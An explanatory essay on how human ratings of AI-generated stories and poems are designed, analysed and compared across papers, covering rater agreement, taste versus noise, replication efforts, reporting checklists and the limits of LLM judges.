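Only the first study has enough judgments to detect a 60 per cent preference reliably. The second would need about 37 raters instead of 20. Adding raters wouldn't be enough for the third, because judgments of four pairs are never worth more than 4 / 0.1 = 40 independent ones, however many people read them. It would need at least 20 pairs to reach the equivalent of 194 independent judgments. In real studies, each rater often judges several texts and each text often has several raters, so the analysis needs a statistical model that allows for both kinds of repetition.

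### Many readers, few stories

The correction can change a published conclusion. Haverals and Martin found that 55.3 per cent of choices favoured GPT-4 when readers had no labels, with a 95 per cent interval of 52.1 to 58.5. That interval assumes that the roughly 930 choices are independent, but they concern only 30 pairs, with about 31 choices for each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 4 and the interval widens to about 49 to 62 per cent, which includes an even split. A ρ of 0.1 would mean that GPT-4's share typically varied by about 16 points from one style to another, which seems plausible given the results for science fiction and the lipogram. So readers did prefer GPT-4's versions of these 30 exercises overall, but it is less certain that they would prefer its versions of 30 others. This problem matters much less for the 13.7-point label effect, because all three groups judged the same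 pairs.

*Bot or not* has far more readers per text, about 280 for each of its six stories. Its averages for those stories should be quite precise. Suppose, though, that stories by the same writer typically differ by 0.4 points in how absorbing readers find them. The difference between the averages of two sets of three stories then has a standard error of

0.4 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.33

Even with unlimited readers, two sets of three stories by that same writer would differ by at least 0.42 points, the size of ChatGPT's lead, about one time in five. One dull human story could account for the whole lead, since scores of 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2 average 1.0. Matching the themes helps somewhat, but the study still supports only the claim that readers found these three ChatGPT stories more absorbing than the three human ones, not that they find ChatGPT's stories more absorbing in general. ChatGPT 4.0 is also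 an old system by late-2026 standards, so even a secure result would be weak evidence about current ones.

Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, used fewer readers but more stories: 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing ranked the endings of 25 Japanese stories. Suppose a team can pay for 600 judgments and ρ is again 0.1. The judgments are worth about 55 independent ones if 100 people compare each of six pairs of stories, but 500 if three people compare each of 200 pairs.

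## When raters disagree, is the measurement bad or do readers differ?

Collecting more judgments makes an average more precise, but it doesn't explain why the judgments differ. Suppose four people rate a poem's originality as 5, 5, 1 and 1. The two low raters may have skimmed the poem or misunderstood the question. Or all four may have read it closely, and the two low raters may have seen its central image many times before.

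People who see disagreement as noise assume that a poem has a true degree of originality, which raters measure with error. They recommend clearer guidelines, training, removing careless raters and averaging the remaining scores. For *DepreSym* (2023), three people labelled sentences for signs of depression, and the researchers treated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for reliable labels.

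Others think that disagreement is often information about taste. Their approach, called perspectivism, keeps each person's judgments as data instead of reducing them to one correct answer. In a related argument, Amidei and colleagues warned in 2018, after studying automatically generated questions, that pushing raters to agree could reward text that is less like human language. Their 2019 follow-up recommends reporting correlations alongside agreement, according to *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026). Differences in strictness don't affect a correlation, but it will be just as low as alpha if readers have opposite tastes.

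Both sides can average ratings, but they interpret the average differently. If disagreement is noise, the average of a large panel approaches the poem's real originality. If disagreement reflects taste, a large panel shows only what its kind of reader thinks on average, and another kind of reader may have a different average.

### Experts who agree without instructions

Some of the best evidence for a shared standard comes from psychology. In 1982 Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people who know a field independently rate the creativity of a set of works. The judges get no training or definition of creativity, and they compare the works with one another rather than with an ideal. A work counts as creative if the judges agree that it is. Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) say in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* that many researchers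 regard the technique as the gold standard for judging creative work.

If creativity were purely a matter of taste, judges without a common definition should hardly agree. Yet when Baer, Kaufman and Gentile had 13 experts rate student writing in 2004, the correlations between judges were 0.66 to 0.79. That figure appears in a compilation from October 2026 by Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. A language model searched for the studies, and a second pass checked each statistic against the original paper. Some of their figures give a sense of the range:

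| What people judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of student writing | 13 experts | r = 0.66–0.79 between judges |
| Creativity of 205 poems | 10 poets | alpha = 0.83 for their average |
| Whether 48 stories pass tests of originality | 3 of 10 experts per story | kappa = 0.40–0.41 |
| Originality of 240 jokes | 3 comedians | kappa = 0.19 |
| Funniness of 10,000 short texts | 20 per text | alpha = 0.12 |
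| Whether a television scene contains parody | 3 trained coders | alpha = 0.82 |

Agreement depends on the works as well as the judges. Suppose the quality of a set of stories has a variance of 4, and judges' ratings of the same story also have a variance of 4, whether from taste, carelessness or anything else. The stories then account for 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5 of the variation in ratings. If an editor removes the best and worst stories and the variance in quality falls to 1, the stories account for only 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, even though the same judges read just as carefully. Student writing probably varies in quality a good deal more than stories by two leading language models.

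Relative judgments also help, because a judge who compares all the works has less trouble deciding what a 3 means. Averaging helps too, but it can't explain the 2004 result, which is for pairs of individual judges. Averaging does explain much of the 0.83 for the ten poets, which corresponds to only about 0.33 for a single poet.

### One rater or an average of several

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can describe the reliability of one rater or of a panel's average. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one figure into the other:

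R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, k is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average. To go the other way:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

The five graduate students who rated Persian texts for *CLIN* first had a session to settle what the criteria meant. Their averages had an ICC of 0.395 for originality and 0.557 for elaboration. For a single student, that implies

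originality: 0.395 / (5 − 4 × 0.395) ≈ 0.12

elaboration: 0.557 / (5 − 4 × 0.557) ≈ 0.20

To get an average with a reliability of 0.8, the researchers would need about 30 such students for originality and 16 for elaboration. The other four qualities fall in between.

The disagreement in these ratings may not all be random. If the students' errors on different questions were independent, the correlation between the average ratings for originality and creativity could be at most √(0.395 × 0.489) ≈ 0.44, but it was 0.58. A student who especially liked a text may have rated it higher on both questions. This evidence is only suggestive, because this version of the ICC counts differences in strictness as error, so the true limit is higher than 0.44.

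The two kinds of figure can differ greatly, as in these pairs, each taken from a single set of ratings.

| Ratings | Panel | One rater | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in synthetic speech | 66 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Inner-life content of psychometric items | 3 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| Originality of Persian texts | 5 | 0.12 | 0.395 |
| Psychological depth of stories, 2024 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Psychological depth of story pairs, 2026 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

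The sarcasm figures come from a 2026 study by Li and others in the October compilation, and those for psychometric items come from *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). The figures for psychological depth are averages over five qualities, so they don't fit the formula exactly. A paper that reported only the 0.92 for sarcasm would appear to show near-perfect agreement, even though two listeners would often have disagreed.

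Even two single-rater figures may not be comparable. The strict rater gave three poems 1, 2 and 3, and the generous one gave them 3, 4 and 5. For these ratings, a consistency ICC is 1 because it ignores the constant gap, while an absolute-agreement ICC is 0.33 because it counts the gap as error. Krippendorff's alpha, with equal steps between ratings, is 0. To interpret "ICC = 0.60", a reader needs to know how many raters there were, whether the figure describes one rater or their average, and whether differences in strictness count as error.

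### Sixty pairs of stories

Harel-Canada and colleagues introduced the Psychological Depth Scale in 2024 to measure how stories affect readers. They collected 143 criteria from 95 articles and books and merged them into five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion provocation and narrative complexity. Five students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated 97 stories from 1 to 5 on each quality. The stories came from amateur writers on Reddit and from models ranging from a small version of Llama 2 to GPT-4.

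Harel-Canada and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for students' ratings. In November 2026, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reported that, for the same ratings, the ICC was 0.24 for one student and 0.60 for the average of five. Like the single-student ICC, alpha describes individual ratings, so it should be close to 0.24, or lower if some students were stricter than others. The 0.72 and the 0.24 can hardly both be correct measures of how well individual students agreed.

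The November researchers tested whether models trained to reason before answering write deeper stories. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 have this training, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 don't. The models wrote stories of about 500 words from 20 premises, mostly from Reddit. GPT-5 wrote one set at its default setting and another with more reasoning, which made three sets of 20 pairs. Seven students judged the pairs, on each quality and overall, without knowing which model had written which story.

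| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | LLM judge's choices for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, default, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5, more reasoning, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | – | 98.3% |

None of the readers' three preferences was significant. Pairs of readers made the same choice 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Alpha averaged 0.070, ranging from 0.018 for narrative complexity to 0.186 for empathy. Averaging five such readers would give an ICC of about 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the students in 2024.

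The researchers argue that the models were so close in quality that taste decided most choices. Close quality and the change of format can together account for the drop in agreement. If readers' opinions follow a normal distribution, a single-reader reliability of 0.24 falls to (2/π) × arcsin(0.24) ≈ 0.15 when readers can only pick a winner. The rest of the drop, from 0.15 to 0.08, would follow if the variance in quality had fallen to a little under half its 2024 level. That is easy to believe, because the earlier stories included some by much weaker models.

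But when two stories are nearly equal and readers can't call a tie, chance can determine their choice as easily as taste can. Low agreement could therefore come from either, and evidence for taste has to come from how the readers disagreed.

### Were the readers careless?

As a precaution, the researchers chose the seven readers from 70 applicants, trained them online and recorded how long they spent on each pair. The readers kept a steady pace, with median times from 108 to 418 seconds. In a survey afterwards, all seven said they were confident in their judgments. Three reported fatigue, and one of them thought it would have changed her answers.

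The fastest reader is a concern because she took 108 seconds for two stories totaling about 1,070 words. Even if she answered the six questions instantly, she would have had to read almost 600 words a minute. The researchers kept her because she was an English major and a professional reader, and because leaving her out changed the reasoning models' share of the votes by at most 1.9 points on any question.

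That second reason is weak. A rater who answered at random would choose the reasoning model about half the time, which is close to the overall 55.2 per cent, so removing her would change the overall share by less than one point. The check can detect a rater with an extreme preference, but it would miss one who answers without reading the texts.

All seven readers also chose the same story overall in three pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that readers agreed when the difference in quality was clear. If readers chose at random, all seven would agree on a given pair one time in 64, so about one of the 60 pairs would be unanimous by chance. Three or more would be unanimous about one time in 15. The readers' comments on these pairs are more convincing because they mention things such as good dialogue and a lack of high stakes.

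### Different weights or different verdicts?

To look for differences in taste, the researchers estimated how well each reader's choices on the five qualities predicted her overall choice. Two readers relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others weighed most of the qualities. For six of the seven readers, the quality that best matched the overall choice agreed with it at a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83.

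A reader who picked a story on a whim and then favoured it on every question would also produce such high values, although one who answered every question at random wouldn't. Each reader's weights are also uncertain because they are estimated from only 60 pairs, and the researchers call the resulting groups exploratory.

Readers disagreed about which story was more authentic (alpha 0.037) as much as about the overall winner (0.038). Their disagreement therefore can't come mainly from weighting qualities differently, because readers who differed only in how much authenticity mattered to them would still agree about which story was more authentic.

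The readers' overall preferences are better evidence of taste. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80 per cent of pairs and another in 37 per cent. Someone choosing at random would almost never reach 80 per cent over 60 pairs, so at least one reader consistently preferred something about these models' writing.

Rough median estimates from the researchers' statistical model suggest that such leanings account for about 10 per cent of the variation in choices on the model's underlying scale, and differences between pairs for about 7 per cent. The remaining 83 per cent could come from readers' responses to particular stories or from chance.

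Some comments seem to reflect differences in taste. In one pair of stories, a minor god repays a woman who has visited his shrine all her life. One reader found the first story more engaging because it depicted the stages of life straightforwardly, while another preferred the second for its deeper portrait of the god. Four readers chose the first and three the second. However, readers left only 112 comments across 420 readings of a pair, and people can easily think of reasons after choosing.

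It seems fair to conclude that these readers differed in taste, but not that taste explains most of their disagreement. Seven students from one university are also too few to show how common each taste is. Replacing the reader who chose the reasoning models 80 per cent of the time with a second reader who chose them 37 per cent of the time would lower the overall share from 55.2 to about 49 per cent.

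### The judge that almost always chose the same side

The LLM judge showed none of this variety, giving the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 59 of the 60 pairs. It scored each new story separately. The researchers had tested several versions of the judge on the 2024 ratings and used the best one for each quality. Together, the chosen versions had a correlation of 0.644 with the students' average ratings.

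Comparing 98.3 per cent with the readers' 55.2 per cent makes the judge's preference look stronger than it was. The judge's figure counts any lead as a win, and the average lead was only 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The readers' figure counts individual votes, so a pair on which readers split four to three adds almost as many votes to one side as to the other.

Comparing the judge with the majority of readers avoids this problem, but the judge still did badly. It agreed with the majority 64.9 per cent of the time across all the questions, but only 30 per cent of the time when choosing the overall winner between the two DeepSeek models. It gave stories with shorter sentences higher scores for engagement (a correlation of −0.70), which may have helped GPT-5 against the wordier GPT-4o. Sentence length can't explain its preference for DeepSeek-R1, whose sentences are about as long as DeepSeek-V3's.

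All five versions of the judge favoured the reasoning models, but three of them used the same underlying model. Even independent judges could share a bias, so high agreement among judges doesn't show that they measure what readers care about.

### Separating error from taste

Researchers often don't separate rating error from differences in taste. For instance, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) model what readers of fiction and humour like, and put noise and personal preference into a single leftover term. To separate the two, a team can have the same people rate some texts twice.

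Suppose two readers' ratings correlate at 0.20, while one reader's repeated ratings of the same texts correlate at 0.70. Then about 20 per cent of the variation is shared opinion, 50 per cent is stable personal taste and 30 per cent is inconsistency. If the repeated ratings correlate at only 0.25, taste accounts for 5 per cent and inconsistency for 75 per cent.

The second session should come weeks later and include new texts, because readers who remember their answers will look more consistent than they are. No reader in the November study saw a story twice, so this calculation isn't possible for that study. Careful readers can be inconsistent too. The English teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues were inconsistent when they went back over their ratings.

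Attention checks can catch people who aren't reading. A team might ask who dies in the story, or include a pair in which one version has its paragraphs shuffled. It shouldn't test attention with a text that everyone is supposed to love, because that would exclude attentive people with unusual taste.

Comparing agreement on two questions about the same texts can also help separate careless rating from real differences between readers. In a 2021 study by Meaney and others, included in Spangher and colleagues' compilation, 20 people rated each of 10,000 short texts. Alpha was 0.12 for humour and 0.52 for offensiveness. Carelessness should have lowered both figures, so it probably isn't the main reason people disagreed about humour. The gap may also arise partly because the texts differed more in offensiveness than in humour.

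If raters disagree because they misunderstood a question, clarifying it should bring their ratings closer together. The three people who labelled sentences for *DepreSym* had an average alpha of 0.32 on the first three symptoms, and it rose to 0.51 after a meeting to resolve ambiguities. Clarification may help less with creative text. The Persian students' instructions defined the lowest originality score as a recognisable cliché or a highly predictable word pair, but the implied reliability of a single student's ratings was still about 0.12.

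Clearer instructions can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarified instructions made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people, on tasks such as rating summaries and health advice. The same could happen with human raters. If a team tells everyone to count unusual metaphors, agreement about originality may rise while the scores become worse at predicting what readers find original. The team can check for this by asking another group of readers the original question.

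Finally, if a reader has stable tastes, her past choices should partly predict her next ones. Hirota and colleagues tested this with experts who scored about 300 product ideas on qualities such as innovativeness. Agreement among the experts was often close to zero. The researchers had a language model predict an expert's score from up to nine earlier scores, given either by that expert or by others. In most cases, it predicted better from the expert's own scores.

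Some of that advantage may come from learning how strict each expert was rather than what she liked. Pairwise choices avoid this problem. The November researchers have released every reader's choices, so anyone could predict a reader's last 20 from her first 40, and then from the other six readers' votes. If her own history predicts them better, she has a taste of her own. If neither predicts them well, her choices may be mostly chance, or they may depend on something in the stories that the predictions leave out.

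## Can results be compared across papers, and what would make that possible?

Suppose paper X reports that a story generator scored 3.8 out of 5 for coherence, while paper Y reports that a different one scored 5.1 out of 7. (Both papers are invented.) To put the scores on one scale from 0 to 1, we subtract the lowest possible rating and divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

X: (3.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.70

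Y: (5.1 − 1) / (7 − 1) ≈ 0.68

X's generator seems slightly better than Y's, but it leads by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale. When Karpinska and colleagues had different crowd workers rate the same human stories on different days, the average coherence score varied by up to 0.19 points. A new group of raters could therefore reverse the order of X and Y even if the two studies were otherwise identical.

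They almost certainly weren't. All of the following would also have to match before anyone could use the two numbers to compare the generators:

- **The question and labels.** X's raters may have judged whether the sentences fit together, and Y's whether the events could happen.
- **The raters.** Teachers and hurried crowd workers can give the same stories quite different scores.
- **The writing task.** It is easier to avoid contradictions in 100 words than in 2,000, and a detailed prompt does some of the plotting.
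- **The selection.** One team may have drawn stories at random and the other picked its favourites.
- **The other texts.** A generated story looks worse beside a good human one.
- **The calculation.** One team may have dropped raters who answered too fast.

Rescaling doesn't correct for any of this. It can also introduce a new difference, because some people avoid the ends of a scale. A rater who never gives the highest score can give at most 0.75 on the five-point scale but 0.83 on the seven-point one.

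### Comparisons that survive

If Y's raters also read stories by an older generator and gave it 4.6, the new generator's lead of 0.5 is much easier to interpret than its score of 5.1. The same people answered the same question about both generators, so a strict panel or an odd question affects both scores.

Two papers can gain some of this advantage by including the same reference texts. Suppose the raters for both X and Y judged the same 20 human stories. X's raters gave them 4.2, which rescales to 0.80, and Y's gave them 5.2, which rescales to 0.70. X's generator is then 0.10 below the human stories and Y's only about 0.02 below, so Y's now looks better. This still assumes that a given distance means the same to both groups of raters, and that both groups want the same things from a story. Karpinska and colleagues also recommend rating human reference texts alongside generated ones, but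 their aim is to help crowd workers settle on how to use the scale.

The most direct way to compare two papers is for both teams to publish their stories. A third team could then ignore the original scores and have one group of readers rate all the stories.

### What papers leave out

Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Amazon Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns, metaphors and other open-ended English text. Fourteen didn't give the number of raters, and six didn't give the number of texts. Thirty-two didn't state the qualifications workers needed, and 35 didn't state their pay. Only 11 mentioned restricting the task to English-speaking countries or testing the workers' English. In Karpinska and colleagues' own experiment, workers from other countries rated coherence about half a point lower.

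*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit with more mixed results. It used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 reported about 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment of raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
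| Guidelines, released with the paper | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Most papers report roughly who the raters were, but not what they were told to do or how well they knew the language. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite AI-generated poetry as a case where language proficiency may be critical.

The model's answers matched a set of hand-coded ones 79.9 per cent of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.2 per cent). The real rates may be lower than those in the table, because the search favoured papers that mention human judgments in the title or abstract. The tasks also include building datasets, which researchers describe more fully than evaluations of a system's output. This may be because they expect others to use a dataset, but may only want an evaluation to show that their system did better than others.

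Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022, the main NLP conferences began asking researchers to complete a checklist about their data and raters. Reporting kept improving after that, but more slowly, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect. This suggests that asking researchers whether they reported something isn't enough to make them report it, though the checklist may still have been useful for formalising habits that were already spreading.

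### Trying to repeat an evaluation

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to have partner laboratories repeat a set of published evaluations to see whether they would give the same results. The team began with papers published between 2018 and 2022 at a leading NLP conference and in a journal, but soon ran short of candidates.

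| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Had a suitable and affordable human evaluation | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All details clear for at least one experiment | 15 |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the 116 papers gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. With the authors' help, the share rose to 13 per cent (15 papers) or 17 per cent (20 papers), depending on which count is used. Authors who replied but couldn't help had most often left a graduate student position, and nobody had kept the files.

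Belz and colleagues chose six experiments and found flaws in five of them. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* later reported flaws in at least one experiment from every paper selected for repetition. The flaws include code that loaded the wrong texts, participants excluded without a rule, and published numbers that didn't match the data. Readers of the original papers couldn't have spotted most of these flaws, however carefully the papers described the method.

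The team therefore decided instead to correct and standardise each evaluation, have two new teams run it, and compare their results with each other. This can show whether a properly run evaluation is repeatable, but not whether the published result was right.

A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), covers repeats that other researchers had already completed. It uses a coefficient of variation to measure how far the new scores were from the old ones. With two scores, this is roughly their difference as a percentage of their average, so scores of 2.2 and 1.8 give about 20.

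The coefficient was 6 for a simple task with two possible answers, 12 to 18 for clarity and fluency on a seven-point scale, and 15 to 34 for grammar, meaning and information on a five-point scale. A coefficient of 15 is enough to make any comparison between X and Y pointless.

Five of the repeated studies also ranked multiple systems, and none reproduced the original ranking on every criterion. This weakens the advice to trust comparisons within a study, though perhaps less than it seems. A swap between two nearly tied systems counts as a changed ranking, just as a clear winner falling to last place does. Some of the studies also seem to have compared only two systems, where any change is a complete reversal. The result shows that rankings are fragile, but not how often a large lead disappears.

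### Same trends, different answers

Researchers have continued this work in the shared tasks ReproGen and later ReproNLP, in which teams repeat published evaluations. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) cites a round for every year from 2021 to 2025.

In *Same Trends, Different Answers*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2023) repeated an evaluation of a task close to creative writing, in which crowd workers judged whether programs' continuations of a short narrative containing an idiom or a simile were plausible. As the title suggests, the general pattern held but the answers changed. In *ReproHum #0033-3* (2024), the same group repeated a test of how fluent people found scientific definitions by three models, and reported comparable relative results but lower absolute scores.

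One would expect this if each new panel has its own standards but mostly agrees with the others about which system is better. This pattern doesn't always hold. *ReproHum #0927-03* tried to repeat a test of how fluent people found a language model's continuations, and couldn't reproduce the original results. Its participants were more inclined to prefer one of the responses. It is hard to tell why, because the team had limited information about the original study and no access to that study's participants or their individual answers.

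Readers agree more easily on plausibility and fluency than on originality. If two panels give a poem different scores for originality, both studies may be sound, because the panels may have different tastes. Running the evaluation twice with the same kind of reader would show how much the average score changes by chance. A team could then tell whether switching to a different kind of reader changes it more.

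### Six pieces of advice

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar end their 2021 survey with six pieces of advice. Here is how the invented team with two versions of a poem generator might follow them.

1. **Define the goals.** The team wants the new version to say less predictable things about a subject than the old one, and writes this down before choosing any questions.
2. **Ask concrete questions.** Instead of "How original is this poem?", raters answer "Does this poem say anything unexpected about its subject?" and copy out the line they have in mind. They also say whether the line makes sense, so that nonsense doesn't pass.
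3. **Test the questionnaire.** Six people try it in person. Two of them turn out to be copying lines with odd spelling, so the team rewrites the instructions. If these people disagree a lot, the team also plans for more than five raters per poem.
4. **Run more than one evaluation.** Other readers see an old and a new poem on the same subject and choose the one that says something less expected.
5. **Report everything.** The paper includes the exact questions and instructions, the order of the poems, how a script drew 20 from each set of 200, and who the raters were.
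6. **Analyse the results.** The old version received 30 top ratings and the new one none. If all 30 went to the same six poems, the team can read those poems to find out what the new version has lost.

None of the 23 papers in the survey discussed testing its questionnaire, so the third piece of advice, to test the questionnaire, would probably change practice most. Testing also takes little effort, since an hour with six people is less work than a failed study.

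Most of this advice improves a single study without making it comparable with others. The advice to be concrete can even make comparison harder. For example, the question of whether "missed steak" sounds like "mistake" is useful for only one pun, so other papers can't reuse it.

Some story generation researchers have found a compromise in questions that are concrete enough to mean much the same to everyone but apply to almost any conventional story, though a surreal one might fail them by design. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (2021) asked judges to compare pairs of stories on grammar, repetition, whether the events occurred in a plausible order, and whether each sentence made sense given its neighbours. The paper lists six earlier publications that used these questions. The last two questions stand in for coherence, which judges can interpret in different ways. The results are still hard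 to compare across papers because each system's share of wins depends on its opponents.

### A form for the details

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a long form that lists what a complete report of a human evaluation should include. Version 3.0 has five sections, covering the paper and its materials, the systems, the texts and raters, the quality criteria, and ethics. Researchers fill in the quality criteria section once for each criterion.

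Belz and Thomson changed the form after using it in many repeated studies. For example, they replaced a single question about the kind of rater with four, on whether raters were experts in the subject, were paid, already knew the researchers, or were the researchers themselves. They also added questions about whether raters agree with their own earlier answers. If a study measured this, the results can help separate inconsistency from differences in taste.

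The poem team could complete the form before collecting any ratings and register it publicly. If it then dropped its two strictest raters, anyone could see that this wasn't planned. A team in another country could use the same form to repeat the study. The form also exports to a format that software can read, so a program could list every difference between two studies. Such a list for X and Y would let readers judge within seconds whether a comparison is worth attempting.

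On the form, researchers give the name and definition of each criterion as the raters saw them, and then the matching name in QCET, the standard list of criteria. The poem team would have trouble with the second step because QCET has no entry for originality. A shared list for creative writing would need several entries for originality, which would differ in what readers compare the poem with.

Belz and Thomson admit that the form takes time, especially at first, but argue that the gain in rigour far outweighs the time spent. That seems right for a study whose main claim depends on human ratings. However, a completed form only helps others see that a question was bad and can't fix it.

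Few papers on evaluation methods focus on reporting. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 that discuss problems with evaluation in NLP and machine learning. It classed 102 as about metrics, a group that includes human evaluation, and only 24 as about reporting. It also found that many recurring concerns are missing from the checklists that conferences and journals use.

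### One protocol or many?

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz and colleagues go beyond better reporting and call for standard evaluation methods that specify both the criterion and the procedure for measuring it. Researchers would test each method once for reproducibility, and later teams could rely on it without repeating the test. At present, a team that invents a questionnaire for one paper doesn't know how much its scores would change with new raters.

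Hämäläinen and Alnajjar oppose a single fixed framework for two reasons. They think researchers don't yet know enough about human evaluation to say exactly how to do it, and that creative text is too varied for any one framework to cover. More research could resolve the first problem. The second is harder to resolve because songs, unlike six-word stories, have to be singable.

The two positions are compatible if each standard covers only one kind of text. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) proposes an evaluation protocol just for very short fiction in Spanish. The protocol's results couldn't be compared with results for song lyrics, but hardly anyone needs to compare a lyric generator with a program that writes microfiction.

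Several poetry studies reused the six Finnish questions from 2012, but even this narrow standard didn't make their results comparable. Readers in the original study saw equal numbers of generated and human poems, while the 17 readers in a study of poems in the style of Emily Dickinson saw ten generated poems and two of hers. An average imagery score of 3.2 would therefore mean something different in each study.

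A standard for one genre should therefore specify more than the questions. It could include a set of reference poems, some good and some bad, which every team would show to its raters along with its own. Teams could then add any questions that suit their program. The reference poems would need replacing periodically, because language models would eventually train on them. Someone would also have to choose the poems, and poets may disagree about which ones are good. But even a disputed set shared by every team would make results easier to compare than a different set in each paper.

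### A judge that never changes

An LLM judge could provide a common standard much more cheaply. If everyone used the same model, prompt and settings, it could score the stories from X and Y in a few minutes, and differences in how strict the panels were would no longer matter. Both teams would only need to publish their stories.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, is a direct test of whether such scores match those of readers. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi took 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five language models. People and an LLM judge rated them from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. These are five of the results:

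| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM: human stories | LLM: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The human raters significantly preferred the AI stories for elaboration and authenticity but showed no significant preference on the other nine qualities. The LLM judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11.

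Statistical significance slightly exaggerates the contrast between people and the judge. For creativity, people rated the AI stories 0.11 points higher and the judge rated them 0.10 points higher. The judge's difference was significant only because its scores varied so little. For elaboration, people favoured the AI stories by more than the judge did. The judge favoured them by more on the other nine qualities, including novelty, where its difference was 0.70 points and people's was 0.15.

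The researchers describe this as self-preference, but the scores can't show whether the judge favours its own writing, AI writing in general or polished prose. The judge gave every AI story a 5 on six of the qualities, including originality and creativity. This ceiling is an even bigger problem than the bias for comparing results across papers. If the generators in two papers both score 5.00, we can't tell which is better. The study tested only one way of using a judge, so a wider scale or direct comparisons might help.

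The judge was not much better at ranking the human stories. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These figures are lower than ordinary correlations would be. With normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Noise in the human ratings also lowers them, but it would be odd for noise alone to reduce surprise to almost zero and leave elaboration at 0.31.

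Simple automatic scores were no better as a substitute for readers. The Creativity Index, for example, measures how little a text borrows from existing writing, and its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07.

Other work from 2026 is more favourable to LLM judges. In *StorySpark*, the judge and the human raters both ranked the new program first. In the study of psychological depth, the judge matched students' ratings from 2024 fairly well, but it strongly favoured the reasoning models in new pairs of stories that divided readers. A judge that matches readers on one set of stories may not match them on stories from newer models, so researchers would have to check it again for each new generation.

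LLMs are more reliable when the answer is in the text. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' model was about as consistent as people at finding what a paper reports about its raters. An LLM could probably also check whether a story follows its prompt or contradicts itself, and those results would be much easier to compare across papers than scores for surprise.

Using the same language model as a judge gives repeatable scores, provided that the model stays available. Models with downloadable weights are safer for this purpose because a company can withdraw a model it hosts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also want researchers to report the exact version, prompt and sampling settings. But repeatable scores can still be wrong. A script that counts adjectives will give a story the same score every time without measuring its creativity. If everyone used the same judge, teams would also have a strong reason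 to tune their generators to its preferences, and its scores would gradually become less informative about readers' judgements.

A sensible way to compare X and Y would be to have the judge score all the stories from both papers, then have 200 people each compare a different pair, with one story from each generator. If the judge and the readers favour the same generator, the judge may be good enough to score similar stories by similar models. If they disagree, the readers' choices should decide, because the stories were written for readers.
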